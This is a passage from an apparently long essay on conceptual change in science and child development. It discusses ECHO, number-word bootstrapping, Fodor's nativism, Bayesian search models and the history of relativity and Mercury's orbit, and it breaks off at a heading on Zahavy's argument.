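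### ECHO

Thagard also wanted to explain why scientists prefer a new system once they have it. His computer program ECHO, which he first described in 1989, scores rival theories by explanatory coherence, meaning how well hypotheses and observations fit together. Each statement is a node with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A positive link joins a hypothesis to each observation it explains, and a negative link joins hypotheses that contradict each other. If an explanation needs several hypotheses, they share the strength of the link, which favours simpler theories. Observations get extra support from a special node whose activation is always 1.

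The program then updates all the nodes repeatedly until they stop changing. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, node $j$ receives a total input of $n_j = \sum_i w_{ij}a_i$, and its new activation is

$$a_j' = (1-\theta)\,a_j + \begin{cases} n_j(1-a_j) & \text{if } n_j > 0,\\ n_j(a_j+1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a rate of decay. Suppose hypothesis A explains two observations and its rival B explains only one of them. With illustrative strengths of 0.04 for explanation, −0.06 for contradiction and 0.05 for the special node, and a decay of 0.05, A settles at about 0.52 and B at about −0.15. B ends up rejected although it explains something and no observation counts against it, because its rival explains more. Observations can lose too, if they fit badly with everything else, so the program could in principle discount a bad measurement.

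To model the choice between phlogiston and oxygen, Thagard entered eight observations and six hypotheses on each side, and the oxygen hypotheses won. He took the material from Lavoisier's attack on the phlogiston theory, so the observations did not include the similarity of metals to one another. The result shows that Lavoisier's argument was coherent by his own standards, but it does not settle the dispute over which facts chemistry had to explain.

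ECHO selects among theories that someone has typed in. It needs no priors, which avoids one difficulty of the Bayesian view, but it explains only how one theory comes to be preferred over another, not where theories come from. Thagard explains their origin through other processes, including abduction, which is inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, and combining existing concepts, as in "sound wave".

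### How children learn the count words

Carey's most detailed example of how children acquire new concepts is how they learn what number words mean. *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes two systems that infants have before they can speak. One represents quantities approximately, and infants can tell two quantities apart only if the ratio between them is large enough. They notice the difference between 8 dots and 16, but not between 8 and 12. The other system keeps track of individual objects, up to a limit of three. Infants who watch three objects go into a box will reach in for all three. If they watch four go in and get one back, they do not keep searching for the rest.

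Neither system can represent exactly fifteen. The approximate one cannot distinguish fifteen from fourteen, and the other has no symbols for numbers, only a symbol for each object.

At about age two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" and to touch objects one by one as they do. At this stage the list means no more to them than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". Carey calls such words placeholders, because children know their order before they know what any of them refers to.

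Children then learn the first few words one at a time. At the earliest stage, a child hands over one penny if an experimenter asks for one, but grabs a handful if asked for two or five, and the handful is no bigger for five. The child learns "two" some six to nine months later, and "three" some months after that. Carey thinks children learn these words much as they learn singular and plural, by matching each word to a remembered set of one, two or three things.

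Comparisons between languages support this. Chinese and Japanese nouns have no plural, and children who speak these languages learn the list of counting words as early as English speakers but take several months longer to learn what "one" means. Russian has one noun form for two, three or four things and another for five or more. Russian children who do not yet know what "three" means hand over fewer things when asked for "three" than when asked for "six".

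By now the child has two ordered series, one of words and one of sets that each contain one more thing than the last. Carey proposes that the child notices an analogy between them and infers by induction that if a word refers to $n$ things, the next word refers to $n+1$. "Seven" then has an exact meaning, though the child may never have matched it to a set of seven. The process takes about a year and a half from when the child learns to recite the list.

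The last step changes how children respond when an experimenter asks for four things and then has them check by counting. Children who have understood counting add or remove things as needed. Those who haven't understood it almost always add more, even if they have just counted to six. Carey also reports that different tasks place a child at the same stage. These results are good evidence for the stages, but weaker evidence that an analogy produces the last one, because nobody can observe the induction.

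Carey finds similar changes later in childhood. Many children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. She argues that they have a single concept, "degree of heaviness", where adults have both weight and density, and that they cannot separate the two without also changing their idea of matter. Children's progress with these ideas predicts how well they understand fractions, and vice versa. Like Kuhn in his later work, she thinks that incommensurability is local and that connected concepts change together.

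### Children's ideas about the Earth

The way children learn the shape of the Earth once looked like an even better example of a small-scale paradigm shift. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, questioned 60 children and asked them to make drawings. They concluded that children first believe the Earth is flat because they assume that the ground is flat and that things fall unless something supports them. When adults tell them that the Earth is round, they try to reconcile this with what they already believe. Some described a hollow ball with people living inside it. Others described a flattened ball, or two Earths, a flat one where people live and a round one in the sky.

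Vosniadou and Brewer called these compromises synthetic models. They thought children could accept a spherical Earth only after reinterpreting the assumptions that led them to think it was flat. In *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (1994), Vosniadou and Brewer found similar compromises, such as the belief that the sun and moon circle a stationary Earth every 24 hours.

Other researchers asked the questions differently and got different results. Nobes, Moore and colleagues had 167 children aged four to eight choose between plastic models and answer forced-choice questions, and found little sign of coherent naive theories. *Is the world round or flat?* tested 59 children aged six to eight and 33 adults with multiple-choice questions, and even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. In *Children's representations of the earth*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee compared the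 methods directly in a study of 59 six-year-olds. Children's answers to questions like the original ones suggested naive models, while their responses to the other methods suggested fragmented knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions may overstate what children understand, since a child can recognise a globe without understanding why people on the underside don't fall off. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, therefore gave the original questions to 44 astronomers. When asked what is below the Earth, 17 said the ground and 16 said the sky or space. More of them described the Earth as a slightly flattened ball than as a round one, and the flattened description was counted as unscientific even though it is correct. Even when judged on their most scientific answers, only 18 of the 42 who completed the drawings qualified as having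 a coherent scientific model.

On four questions comparable across studies, the astronomers averaged 2.48 scientific answers. Six- and seven-year-olds averaged 1.93 with the original wording but 3.25 with clearer wording, which asked them, for example, to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship.

The questions are ambiguous. However, the scoring classed the remaining astronomers as having mixed, inconsistent ideas, and none as believing in a flat, hollow or double Earth. The result shows that the test can make someone with a clear theory look confused, but not that it can make them appear to believe in a hollow Earth. Nobes and colleagues also report a finding that is more damaging to the original claim. When researchers repeated the 1992 study, they got similar results with the original scoring, but a statistical test for coherence gave no evidence of naive models.

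Some double Earths may also come from the two meanings of the word "earth". The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses a girl called Darcy, who said that the earth is round but agreed that it is not round if "earth" means the ground. Her answers were consistent, and adults use the word in both senses too.

If young children have only fragments of knowledge about the Earth, they have no old framework to overthrow, and learning its shape mostly means filling gaps. This weakens the comparison between learning the Earth's shape and a scientific revolution, but the evidence from counting is stronger because it depends on what children do when they hand over objects. DiSessa and Sherin (1998), in *What changes in conceptual change?*, complained that researchers could not describe conceptual change properly until they said exactly what changes. That complaint still seems fair, since researchers can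 interpret the same answers from children as a theory, a set of fragments or a misunderstanding of the question.

### Maxwell's series of models

Carey thinks scientists use the same kind of bootstrapping, except that they have to invent their own placeholders. Kepler, for example, coined *vis motrix* for whatever the sun emits that moves the planets, and then filled in its properties by analogy with light and magnetism. The parallel with counting is loose, since Kepler understood his hypothesis from the start, while a two-year-old doesn't know what "six" means. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian has studied a richer case, James Clerk Maxwell's work on the electromagnetic field.

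After two centuries of Newtonian physics, physicists were used to forces that act instantly at a distance. Michael Faraday suspected that electric and magnetic effects instead take time to spread through the space between bodies, and Maxwell wanted a mathematical theory of this. Psychologists usually describe analogy as finding a solved problem and applying its solution to a new one. Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, argues that Maxwell could not do that because no suitable solved problem existed. He had to build one by making models that combined features of fluids and machines with experimental findings about electricity and magnetism.

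*Maxwell*, a set of NYU lecture notes, divides Maxwell's work into three stages. In 1856 Maxwell looked for mathematics to express Faraday's lines of force. In 1861 he imagined a medium full of vortices to represent magnetism. Neighbouring vortices that turn the same way would rub against each other, so he put small idle wheels between them, as an engineer would between two gears. The movement of these wheels represented an electric current, and a build-up of them represented charge.

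The model led him to something he had not put into it. According to *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, Maxwell argued, partly for mechanical reasons, that the medium must be somewhat elastic, and on that basis he added a term to Ampère's law, which relates magnetism to currents. In modern notation the law changed as follows:

$$\nabla \times \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{J} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \nabla \times \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{J} + \frac{\partial \mathbf{D}}{\partial t}.$$

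Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the magnetic field, $\mathbf{J}$ the current and $\mathbf{D}$ the electric displacement. With the new term, a changing electric field has magnetic effects even where no current flows. Maxwell could then calculate that disturbances travel through the medium at the speed of light, and he concluded that light is electromagnetic.

According to CogSci Summaries, Nersessian's analysis also uses the mechanics of the model to explain why Maxwell at first had the displacement current running in the wrong direction. In 1865 he replaced the vortices with a more general argument about energy and motion. Davies (1999) summarises Nersessian as concluding that Maxwell's laws describe a system that cannot be translated back into the mechanics he had used to build it.

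Nersessian (2024), in *How Do Scientists Think?*, uses this history to argue that Kuhn compared only the beginning and end of a revolution, such as Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass, and so mistook a long series of reasoned steps for a sudden switch. Physicists trained in Newton's tradition had to develop field theory before anyone could arrive at relativity. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, adds that philosophers had concentrated on how scientists choose between finished systems and neglected how they construct them.

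A historian who reconstructs a famous success from surviving papers may make it look more orderly than it was. Nersessian's group therefore also observed laboratories at work. One laboratory grew networks of rat neurons in a dish and tried to make them learn. The researchers took the word "burst" from studies of single neurons, treated bursts of activity across the dish as noise, and spent over a year finding a way to suppress them, but the network still did not learn. One researcher then built a computer simulation of a dish and saw in its display that bursts spread in only a few patterns. The researchers began to think of bursts as possible signals, which helped them work out how to train the network. This was a modest change by Kuhn's standards, but the observers could record it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

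### Many steps, but not in a fixed language

Nersessian calls Maxwell's method "incremental bootstrapping", and in Carey's account children take a year and a half to understand counting. Nersessian and Carey therefore agree with the evolutionary view that conceptual change takes many steps, each building on the last. But they deny that these steps are small edits to a theory in a fixed language.

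Maxwell's correction to Ampère's law is a good test of the difference because it adds only one term to the equation. A program that already had the symbol $\mathbf{D}$ could add that term in one step, along with a great many useless ones. But in 1861 the symbol stood for a displacement in an elastic medium, and Maxwell had no reason to introduce it until he had imagined that medium. When he later gave up the vortices he had pictured in the medium, he kept the term and changed what it meant. A record of the equations alone would leave out most of this work.

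Supporters of the evolutionary view can answer that Maxwell was combining pieces he already had, since Bramley and colleagues count analogy as the reuse of a stored piece. Nersessian would agree that he started with existing pieces, but she argues that a hybrid model has constraints that none of its sources had.

Carey makes a more specific argument about counting. An infant who compares two small sets by pairing off their members uses numerical information but has no symbol for a number. She argues that bootstrapping creates symbols for information that was previously only implicit in how such comparisons work. An incremental model edits symbols, so it cannot edit information that has no symbol. A modeller could supply the missing symbols at the start, as some computational models of number learning do, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a learner must have had them all along. Either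 way, the model would begin with part of what Carey wants to explain.

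## Can small changes to a theory reach a different framework?

If Fodor was right that learners already have every concept they seem to learn, this is true of chemists as well as infants. Lavoisier had to be able to think about oxygen before he could test the hypothesis that burning bodies take it up, so he cannot have got the concept by testing that hypothesis. Likewise, an incremental model cannot test a theory that its language cannot express, and small changes may not lead it even to a theory that it can express.

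### Fodor's argument

Fodor assumed that learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience. In a typical experiment, people see shapes of different sizes and colours and have to work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. People have to consider the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, which requires the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*. They then learn from the experiment which combination of these concepts the word stands for. Fodor called this fixing a belief, and he denied that it gives anyone a new concept.

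Rule and Piantadosi (2025) describe in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* how Fodor's argument became more extreme over the years. In 1975 Fodor argued that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the one they already have. If a new concept is a combination of old ones, the old language could already express it. If it isn't, no hypothesis in the old language can state what it is, so the learner has nothing to test. In 1981 he added that hardly any everyday word can be defined in simpler terms, and that nearly every concept with its own word, including *carburetor*, must therefore be innate. He admitted that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he thought people could not learn even the concept *green or triangular*, because anyone who can state the hypothesis can already think of things as green or triangular.

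Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them, through brain processes that are not reasoning. Applied to science, his argument implies that either a revolution rearranges concepts scientists already had, or the new concepts come from something other than inference.

Some designers of incremental models have conceded part of this. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, describe a program that learns simple theories, such as a theory of magnetism, by randomly changing sets of laws. The program's grammar can generate every theory it will ever consider, and evidence only moves probability between them. They write that, in this sense, learning "cannot really involve the discovery of anything 'new'", though they think it can in another sense.

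### Languages that can express any computation

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning cannot increase the expressive power of a mind with unlimited resources, but they argue that such a mind already has the maximum. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine can imitate every other machine of its kind, given the right instructions. Some of these universal machines need fewer than two dozen rules, and most programming languages are universal too. Adding a function to Python may make a program much shorter, but it doesn't let Python compute anything new. People can learn to use universal systems and reason about them, which Rule and Piantadosi take as evidence that human minds are universal. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can express all of them from the start.

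This is a good reply to the claim that an incremental model could never express a revolutionary theory, at least if a computer can work out what the theory predicts. But it depends on treating concepts as computations. A program that calculates the weight of a calx from the weight of the metal does the same sum whether its author believes that the metal gains oxygen or that it loses phlogiston of negative weight. Being able to write the program may therefore not be the same as having the chemist's concept.

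Real minds also have limited memory, so learning can extend what they can express. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot express a theory that needs six. But if it stores two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can express the theory by combining the two names. Fodor knew about such limits but thought they were theoretically uninteresting, because his argument concerned minds with unlimited resources. They matter a great deal for the history of science, because scientists have limited time and memory.

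The philosopher Georges Rey makes a related distinction in his criticism of Carey's bootstrapping. He accepts that bootstrapping may increase the expressive power a mind has in practice, but not what its symbols could express in principle. Carey (2014) replies that bootstrapping creates new primitives and so increases expressive power.

Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, finds a different gap in the argument. Fodor infers that anyone who considered a hypothesis already had the ability to think it. But a person can draw ball number 58 at random from a bag of 10,000 without being able to draw it at will. Likewise, a mind that generates hypotheses at random could come up with a theory it could not have produced on demand.

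In Deigan's example, a child divides objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. A random change to this theory adds a third class of objects, which are attracted to magnets but not to each other. The child keeps the new theory because it explains why a nail sticks to a magnet but not to another nail, and can use the concept *magnetic* from then on.

The objection that the grammar contained the magnetic theory all along may be true, but it doesn't explain why one child has the concept and another does not. The children differ in how likely they are to arrive at it, and that likelihood depends on the search.

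### Learning to count with fifteen primitives

The most detailed test of these ideas uses number words. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) describes a model that must learn which number word goes with a given set of objects. Its language has 15 primitives. Three test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, and others combine sets, select an object, or apply logical terms such as "not" and "if". Programs in this language can also move forwards and backwards along a memorised list of number words, and can call themselves.

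These are enough to write a program that counts. If the set has one member, the program returns "one". Otherwise it removes an object, finds the word for the remaining set, and returns the next word on the list. Given three ducks, it removes two, one at a time, gets "one" for the last duck, and then moves along the list to "two" and "three".

The model's training data paired sets with number words, each appearing roughly as often as adults use it with children, and included some errors. The model searched by regrowing randomly chosen parts of a program and applying the Metropolis rule. Its prior favoured short programs and penalised programs that call themselves, by a factor of about 72 billion in the main example. The model learned the meaning of "one", then "two", then "three", and then switched to the counting program, which gave it all the remaining words at once. Children go through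 much the same stages.

The switch happens because a program that handles each word separately gets longer with every word, while the counting program stays the same length. The rare examples of larger numbers build up until they outweigh the penalty. The model therefore reorganises its knowledge suddenly, although its rule for weighing evidence never changes.

The model also provides an answer to an older objection to bootstrapping. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argued in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* that the first few number words do not determine the rest, because a child could conclude that the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. In the model, a program for circular numbers scores worse than the counting program because it is longer and gives the wrong words for large sets. When given data in which a set of six was called "one", a set of seven "two" and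 so on, the model instead learned the circular system.

But the search needed help to find the circular system, even though the system was expressible from the beginning. Because the correct program was so complex, the researchers added special proposals that favoured certain kinds of self-calling program. They also ran the ordinary search for a million steps at a time. They did not claim that children search this way.

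Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, replied that the model supports Fodor, because it recombines 15 primitives that its designers selected in advance, and so what it ends up with is continuous with what it had at the start. They also pointed out that what it learns is consistent with the numbers stopping at ten or looping from ten back to one. The program is given the list of words, and would follow it even if "one" came after "ten". Piantadosi and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not explain how children learn that the next word is always a new one.

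Rips and colleagues seem right about the primitives, and later work strengthens their criticism. In *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, Riley, Savelson and Singh (2023) ran the same model with different primitives and word frequencies. The model reached the natural numbers through the stages seen in children only when both the primitives and the frequencies were very restricted. Its language also isn't universal, although Piantadosi and colleagues say it would be simple to make it so. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that a search through a universal language, which contains far more wrong answers, would find counting in a reasonable time.

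In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues try to avoid building in the answer. Their model can create a new type of object, such as a number that exists apart from any set of things, when it detects that moving one word along the counting list matches adding one object to a set. But it chooses among only 75 candidate systems for whole numbers and 110 for fractions. The designers wrote these candidates, which include the stages that children go through, so the model shows only why a learner might prefer the new system once it is among the candidates.

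### Getting past a worse theory

Suppose three theories, A, B and C, lie in a row, so that a search can get from A to C only through B. Relative to A, their log posteriors (natural logarithms of posterior probability) are 0, −12 and +5. C is about 148 times as probable as A, and A is about 163,000 times as probable as B. At each step the search proposes a move left or right with equal probability and uses the Metropolis rule to accept or reject it.

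B might be a theory in which only some of the categories have been changed. For example, a chemist who moved from the phlogiston theory to the oxygen theory one category at a time could pass through a theory in which metals and calxes are both elements. It would then be very hard to explain how heating turns one into the other.

From A, half of the proposals go left, where there is nothing, and the search stays put. The other half go to B, and the search accepts each of these with probability $e^{-12}$. It therefore needs $2e^{12}$ steps on average to get to B. From B, both neighbours are better, so it moves to A or C with equal chance. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the expected numbers of steps to C from A and from B, then

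$$t_A = 2e^{12} + t_B \quad\text{and}\quad t_B = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_A, \quad\text{so}\quad t_A = 4e^{12} + 2 \approx 651{,}000.$$

A scientist who tried one revision a day would need almost 1,800 years. If B were only 3 below A, the same calculation would give $4e^3 + 2$, or about 82 days.

| How far B is below A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected steps from A to C | 82 | 1,616 | 32,414 | 651,021 |

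The score of C does not appear in the formula. The search would take just as long to find C even if C were a billion times as probable as A, because the rule compares only neighbouring theories. The score does affect the return from C to A, which would take about 97 million steps, so a search that has found the better theory will usually stay there.

This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a real theory has many neighbours. If a theory D to the left of A also led to C and was only 3 below A, the expected time would fall back to about 82 steps. Bramley and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a better theory lies close to the current one. Nobody has shown, either, that every path between two historical frameworks passes through a theory as bad as B.

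Such obstacles are likely among theories made of symbols because, as Ullman and colleagues note, these theories lack the smooth slope that many neural networks follow as they learn.

### Four ways to shorten the path

A learner can go from A to C without ever holding B if it has stored the necessary pair of changes as a single concept, perhaps while working on another problem. If one proposal in a hundred uses that concept, the learner will reach C in about 100 steps. Whether this counts as incremental depends on where the concept came from. If the learner built it in small steps, each of which helped with the other problem, the whole history is incremental. If the modeller supplied it, the modeller has done the hardest part of the search.

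Occasional large proposals also avoid B. In the egg problem, a learner that wrote a new rule at every tenth step, with one chance in 31,104 of getting the right one, would need about 311,000 steps on average to find it. That is quicker than the 651,000 steps in the three-theory example, but each extra choice in a longer rule would multiply the time. Das and colleagues make large proposals more useful by using an analogy to suggest them. Their model mostly proposes systems that differ from the current one by a single definition, but it makes a larger change when the analogy suggests one. Such a model is incremental except at the step that changes the framework.

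A scientific community can search in many places at once. If a thousand identical searchers start from A and work independently, the first will reach C after about 650 steps on average. By then the group will have made about 651,000 attempts, so it saves time but not effort. A varied group can save effort too. If one member weighs the evidence differently and puts B only 3 below A, that person needs about 82 steps. This fits Kuhn's view that disagreement spreads the risk. Bramley and colleagues similarly suggest that a large, diverse group explores more theories than any one mind can.

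Each searcher in such a group may take only small steps, but the others can hear about C and switch to it directly from A, a jump they would almost never have proposed in their own search. A revolution can therefore be gradual for the person who worked it out and sudden for nearly everyone else.

The remaining method is to accept worse theories temporarily. Programmers do this by dividing every difference in score by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 4, the drop of 12 counts as a drop of 3, and the search again needs only about 82 steps. But it also becomes more likely to leave C, and would return to A after about 282 steps. In the long run it would spend about 77 per cent of its time at C, compared with more than 99 per cent at the normal temperature.

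Ullman and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing, which starts with a high tolerance for worse theories and gradually reduces it. Each change is still small, so the model remains incremental. However, its measure of success no longer explains why it kept B, and someone has to decide how tolerant it should be and for how long. Copernicus's followers could not have known in advance how long their system would take to become more accurate than Ptolemy's.

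### Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein on time

The origin of special relativity poses a different problem, because two theories with the same equations gave different accounts of what time is. In the 1890s most physicists thought that light was a wave in the ether, a medium that filled all space. The earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so they expected to detect its motion through the ether. Careful experiments found no sign of it.

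In 1895 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed that Maxwell's equations keep almost the same form for a system moving through the ether if one replaces the time $t$ with a "local time",

$$t' = t - \frac{vx}{c^2},$$

where $v$ is the system's speed, $x$ is position along the direction of motion and $c$ is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical aid. The true time was $t$, the time of the ether.

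In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave local time a physical meaning. Imagine two people 300,000 kilometres apart, one directly behind the other, both moving through the ether at 30 kilometres a second. The one behind sends a flash of light at time zero. The one in front believes they are both at rest, assumes the light took one second, and sets a clock to one second when it arrives. But the person in front was moving away from the light, so it took about 1.0001 seconds. The second clock is therefore slow by a ten-thousandth of a second, which is the $vx/c^2$ in Lorentz's formula. Local time is the time such clocks show, and the two people cannot discover the error by exchanging more signals.

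Lorentz extended his equations in 1904, and Poincaré put them into their modern form in 1905 and named them after him:

$$x' = \frac{x - vt}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}, \qquad t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

Albert Einstein derived the same equations that year in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*. He started from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and light in empty space has the same speed however its source moves. He also used light signals to define what it means for distant clocks to agree. But he concluded that neither clock is wrong when observers in relative motion disagree about whether two events happened at the same time, because there is no true time. His theory did not need the ether. Poincaré kept the ether and continued to distinguish true time from apparent time. Lorentz later wrote that his main mistake had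 been to treat only $t$ as the true time.

Lorentz's completed theory and Einstein's give the same probability to every measurement of light, clocks and moving charges, so a search that scores equations by their predictions would score them equally. Physicists at the time could not use such measurements to choose between the two theories either. When Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons in 1906, he tested the predictions of Lorentz and Einstein as a single theory and thought that his results refuted it.

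A score that also rewards simplicity would do somewhat better. Lorentz's theory gives every object a speed through the ether, but that speed has no effect on any measurement. If a program included this speed as a variable that always cancelled out, deleting the variable would make the program shorter and raise its prior. An ordinary incremental model could make this small edit. But the remaining equations would still not specify whether $t'$ is a kind of time or a convenient fiction.

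A model that represented interpretations might capture the change. In a network like Thagard's, "local time" could begin as a kind of mathematical aid, become a kind of clock reading, and end up as a kind of time. These are roughly the positions of Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein, and each is a short step from the one before. No step makes the predictions worse, so this path has no equivalent of theory B. But a search guided only by predictions would accept any other reinterpretation that didn't worsen them just as readily, so nothing would steer it toward Einstein's.

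The change would have to score better on something other than prediction. One candidate is scope, in Kuhn's sense. Lorentz had to assume that motion affects the forces holding solid bodies together in the same way as it affects electrical forces. In Einstein's theory this follows from the principle that every law, including the law of gravity, is the same for all uniformly moving observers. His attempt to fit gravity in led him to general relativity. A score for scope could favour Einstein's interpretation in 1905, but a designer who knows that physicists came to accept it may find it too easy to choose a score that does.

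The historical record does not show that Einstein went through these three steps. He knew Lorentz's 1895 work but said he had not seen the 1904 paper, and he had read Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* with friends. Historians disagree about how much he took from Poincaré. The intermediate positions were in print, so a gradual path was possible, but Einstein may have taken another one.

### A test that could decide the question

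The counting models used primitives chosen by people who already knew what the programs were supposed to find. A more convincing test would be whether a model given only the old framework's vocabulary could reach the new framework. For relativity, that vocabulary might be the terms in Lorentz's 1895 book and ordinary descriptions of clocks, measuring rods and light signals. The designers would have to fix the vocabulary, the permitted changes and the measure of success before the search began. They should also use the same settings on several other revolutions, since a set of primitives that works for only one was probably chosen to suit it.

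To reach special relativity, the model would have to treat the times of two moving observers as equally real and use that idea to restrict laws that have nothing to do with light. Producing the Lorentz equations would not be enough, because Lorentz and Poincaré had them too. Doing both would show that small changes can lead from one framework to another without a designer's help. A failure would be weaker evidence, since a search can be two steps from a much better theory and still need hundreds of thousands of attempts to reach it.

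## What would move a learner to abandon a theory that predicts well?

An incremental model normally abandons a theory because another one fits the data better. At the start of the twentieth century, no theory fitted the motions of the planets better than Newton's theory of gravity. Smith's *Closing the Loop* reports that it predicted their positions to within 2 or 3 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein had nevertheless replaced it with general relativity by the end of 1915. Newton's theory left very little error to drive a search for a replacement, and most of that error came from one planet.

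### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 observers found Neptune within 1 degree of the spot, as *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) recounts. Le Verrier wrote in the same year that changing the law of gravitation would be a last resort, after every other explanation had failed. The French text is in Laskar (2017), *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*.

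In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, moves forward slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains most but not all of this movement. Le Verrier put the excess at 38 arcseconds per century, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 43. Mercury goes round the sun about 415 times in a century, so the unexplained part is roughly a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit.

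Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Several people thought they had seen it in 1859 and 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which would make it about as easy to see as Mercury. Failed searches did not end the belief immediately. Nautilus' *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* attributes this to how strong the case for Vulcan had seemed. Astronomers also proposed that the missing mass was spread around a ring of dust or asteroids, but a ring would have disturbed Mercury and Venus in ways that nobody observed.

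Smith argues that astronomers in this period mostly used such discrepancies to find out what other forces were at work, while taking the law of gravity for granted. They accepted a proposed source only if it made some further difference that they could check. Neptune met this requirement because people could see it, but Vulcan did not. An incremental model would need the same requirement. If its only data were Mercury's orbit, it could give Vulcan whatever mass fitted, and nothing would lead it to drop the planet.

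### Hall's exponent

By 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall thought that no explanation was left standing. In Hall, *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, he tried changing the law. Newton's force falls off as $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance. Suppose it falls off as $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead, with $\delta$ very small. A formula that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had found in 1873 gives the angle between the nearest and farthest points of a nearly circular orbit as

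$$\frac{180^\circ}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} \approx 180^\circ\left(1+\frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

A full orbit is twice this, so the perihelion advances by about $180^\circ \times \delta$ per orbit. With $\delta = 0.00000016$, that is 0.104 arcseconds, or 43 arcseconds over 415 orbits.

Hall's change to the exponent looks like the smallest possible edit to a rule tree because it replaces one number, whereas Vulcan adds a body with a mass and six numbers to describe its orbit. A model that measured changes this way would try the exponent first, but astronomers spent 35 years on Vulcan before Hall published. They seem to have measured the size of a change by how many predictions it disturbs. A small planet near the sun affects only its neighbours, but a new exponent affects every orbit. Astronomers had also found Neptune by proposing an unseen planet. After that success, a learner that stores useful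 pieces, like the one Bramley and colleagues describe, would propose another unseen planet more readily.

Hall's law failed because it applied so widely. The same $\delta$ should advance the Moon's orbit by 0.104 arcseconds each month, or about 140 arcseconds per century, and Hall himself had suggested that the Moon's motion might reveal a fault in the law. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, a cosmology review that recalls the episode, points out that the Moon's observed motion ruled out such an effect.

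General relativity gives the extra advance per orbit, in radians, as

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is Newton's constant of gravitation, $M$ the sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ its eccentricity, a measure of how elongated it is. Astronomers and physicists had measured all of these for other purposes. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century, with nothing left to adjust.

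Bayes' rule favours a theory that predicts the observed figure without an adjustable parameter. For Hall's law to come within about 1.3 arcseconds of that figure, its exponent has to lie in a range only 0.00000001 wide. If a modeller spreads the prior evenly over exponents from 1.5 to 2.5, that range gets a probability of 1 in 100 million. General relativity incurs no such penalty for predicting 43 arcseconds, although it incurs a large one for the complexity of its mathematics.

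### Could small corrections have reached the right number?

Wells (2011), in *When effective theories predict*, makes the best case for an incremental route. A modern physicist treats every theory as an approximation and expects small extra terms to appear somewhere. Wells imagines a scientist called Bob who thinks this way in Newton's time and multiplies the sun's gravitational potential by a correction,

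$$\frac{GMm}{r}\left(1+\frac{R}{r}\right),$$

where $m$ is the planet's mass and $R$ is an unknown length. Any positive $R$ makes the perihelion advance, so Bob would have been surprised only if Mercury's had stayed put. Wells also argues that one could have estimated the size of the effect in advance.

Bob needs an $R$ of about 4.5 kilometres to get 43 arcseconds. The sun's mass, the constant of gravitation and the speed of light combine into only one length, $GM/c^2$, which is about 1.5 kilometres. Using it for $R$ gives about 14 arcseconds, a third of the right answer. The correction also has to grow with the mass of the central body. If $R$ were 4.5 kilometres everywhere, the Moon's orbit would turn by about five extra degrees per century, and astronomers would have noticed that long before Le Verrier. Bob could learn this from the Moon and fix his law with one more small edit. It would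 then match general relativity's figure for every planet once he had fitted a single factor of 3.

This shows that small edits could have reached the right orbits, but choosing the speed of light as gravity's speed relies on hindsight. Wells reports that Laplace considered whether gravity takes time to travel and thought it would have to move millions of times faster than light. Bob would also still have a force acting across flat space, and his law does not imply that clocks run slower near the sun. In the terms of the earlier chapters, he has fixed the prediction without stating the new theory.

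### Zahavy's argument

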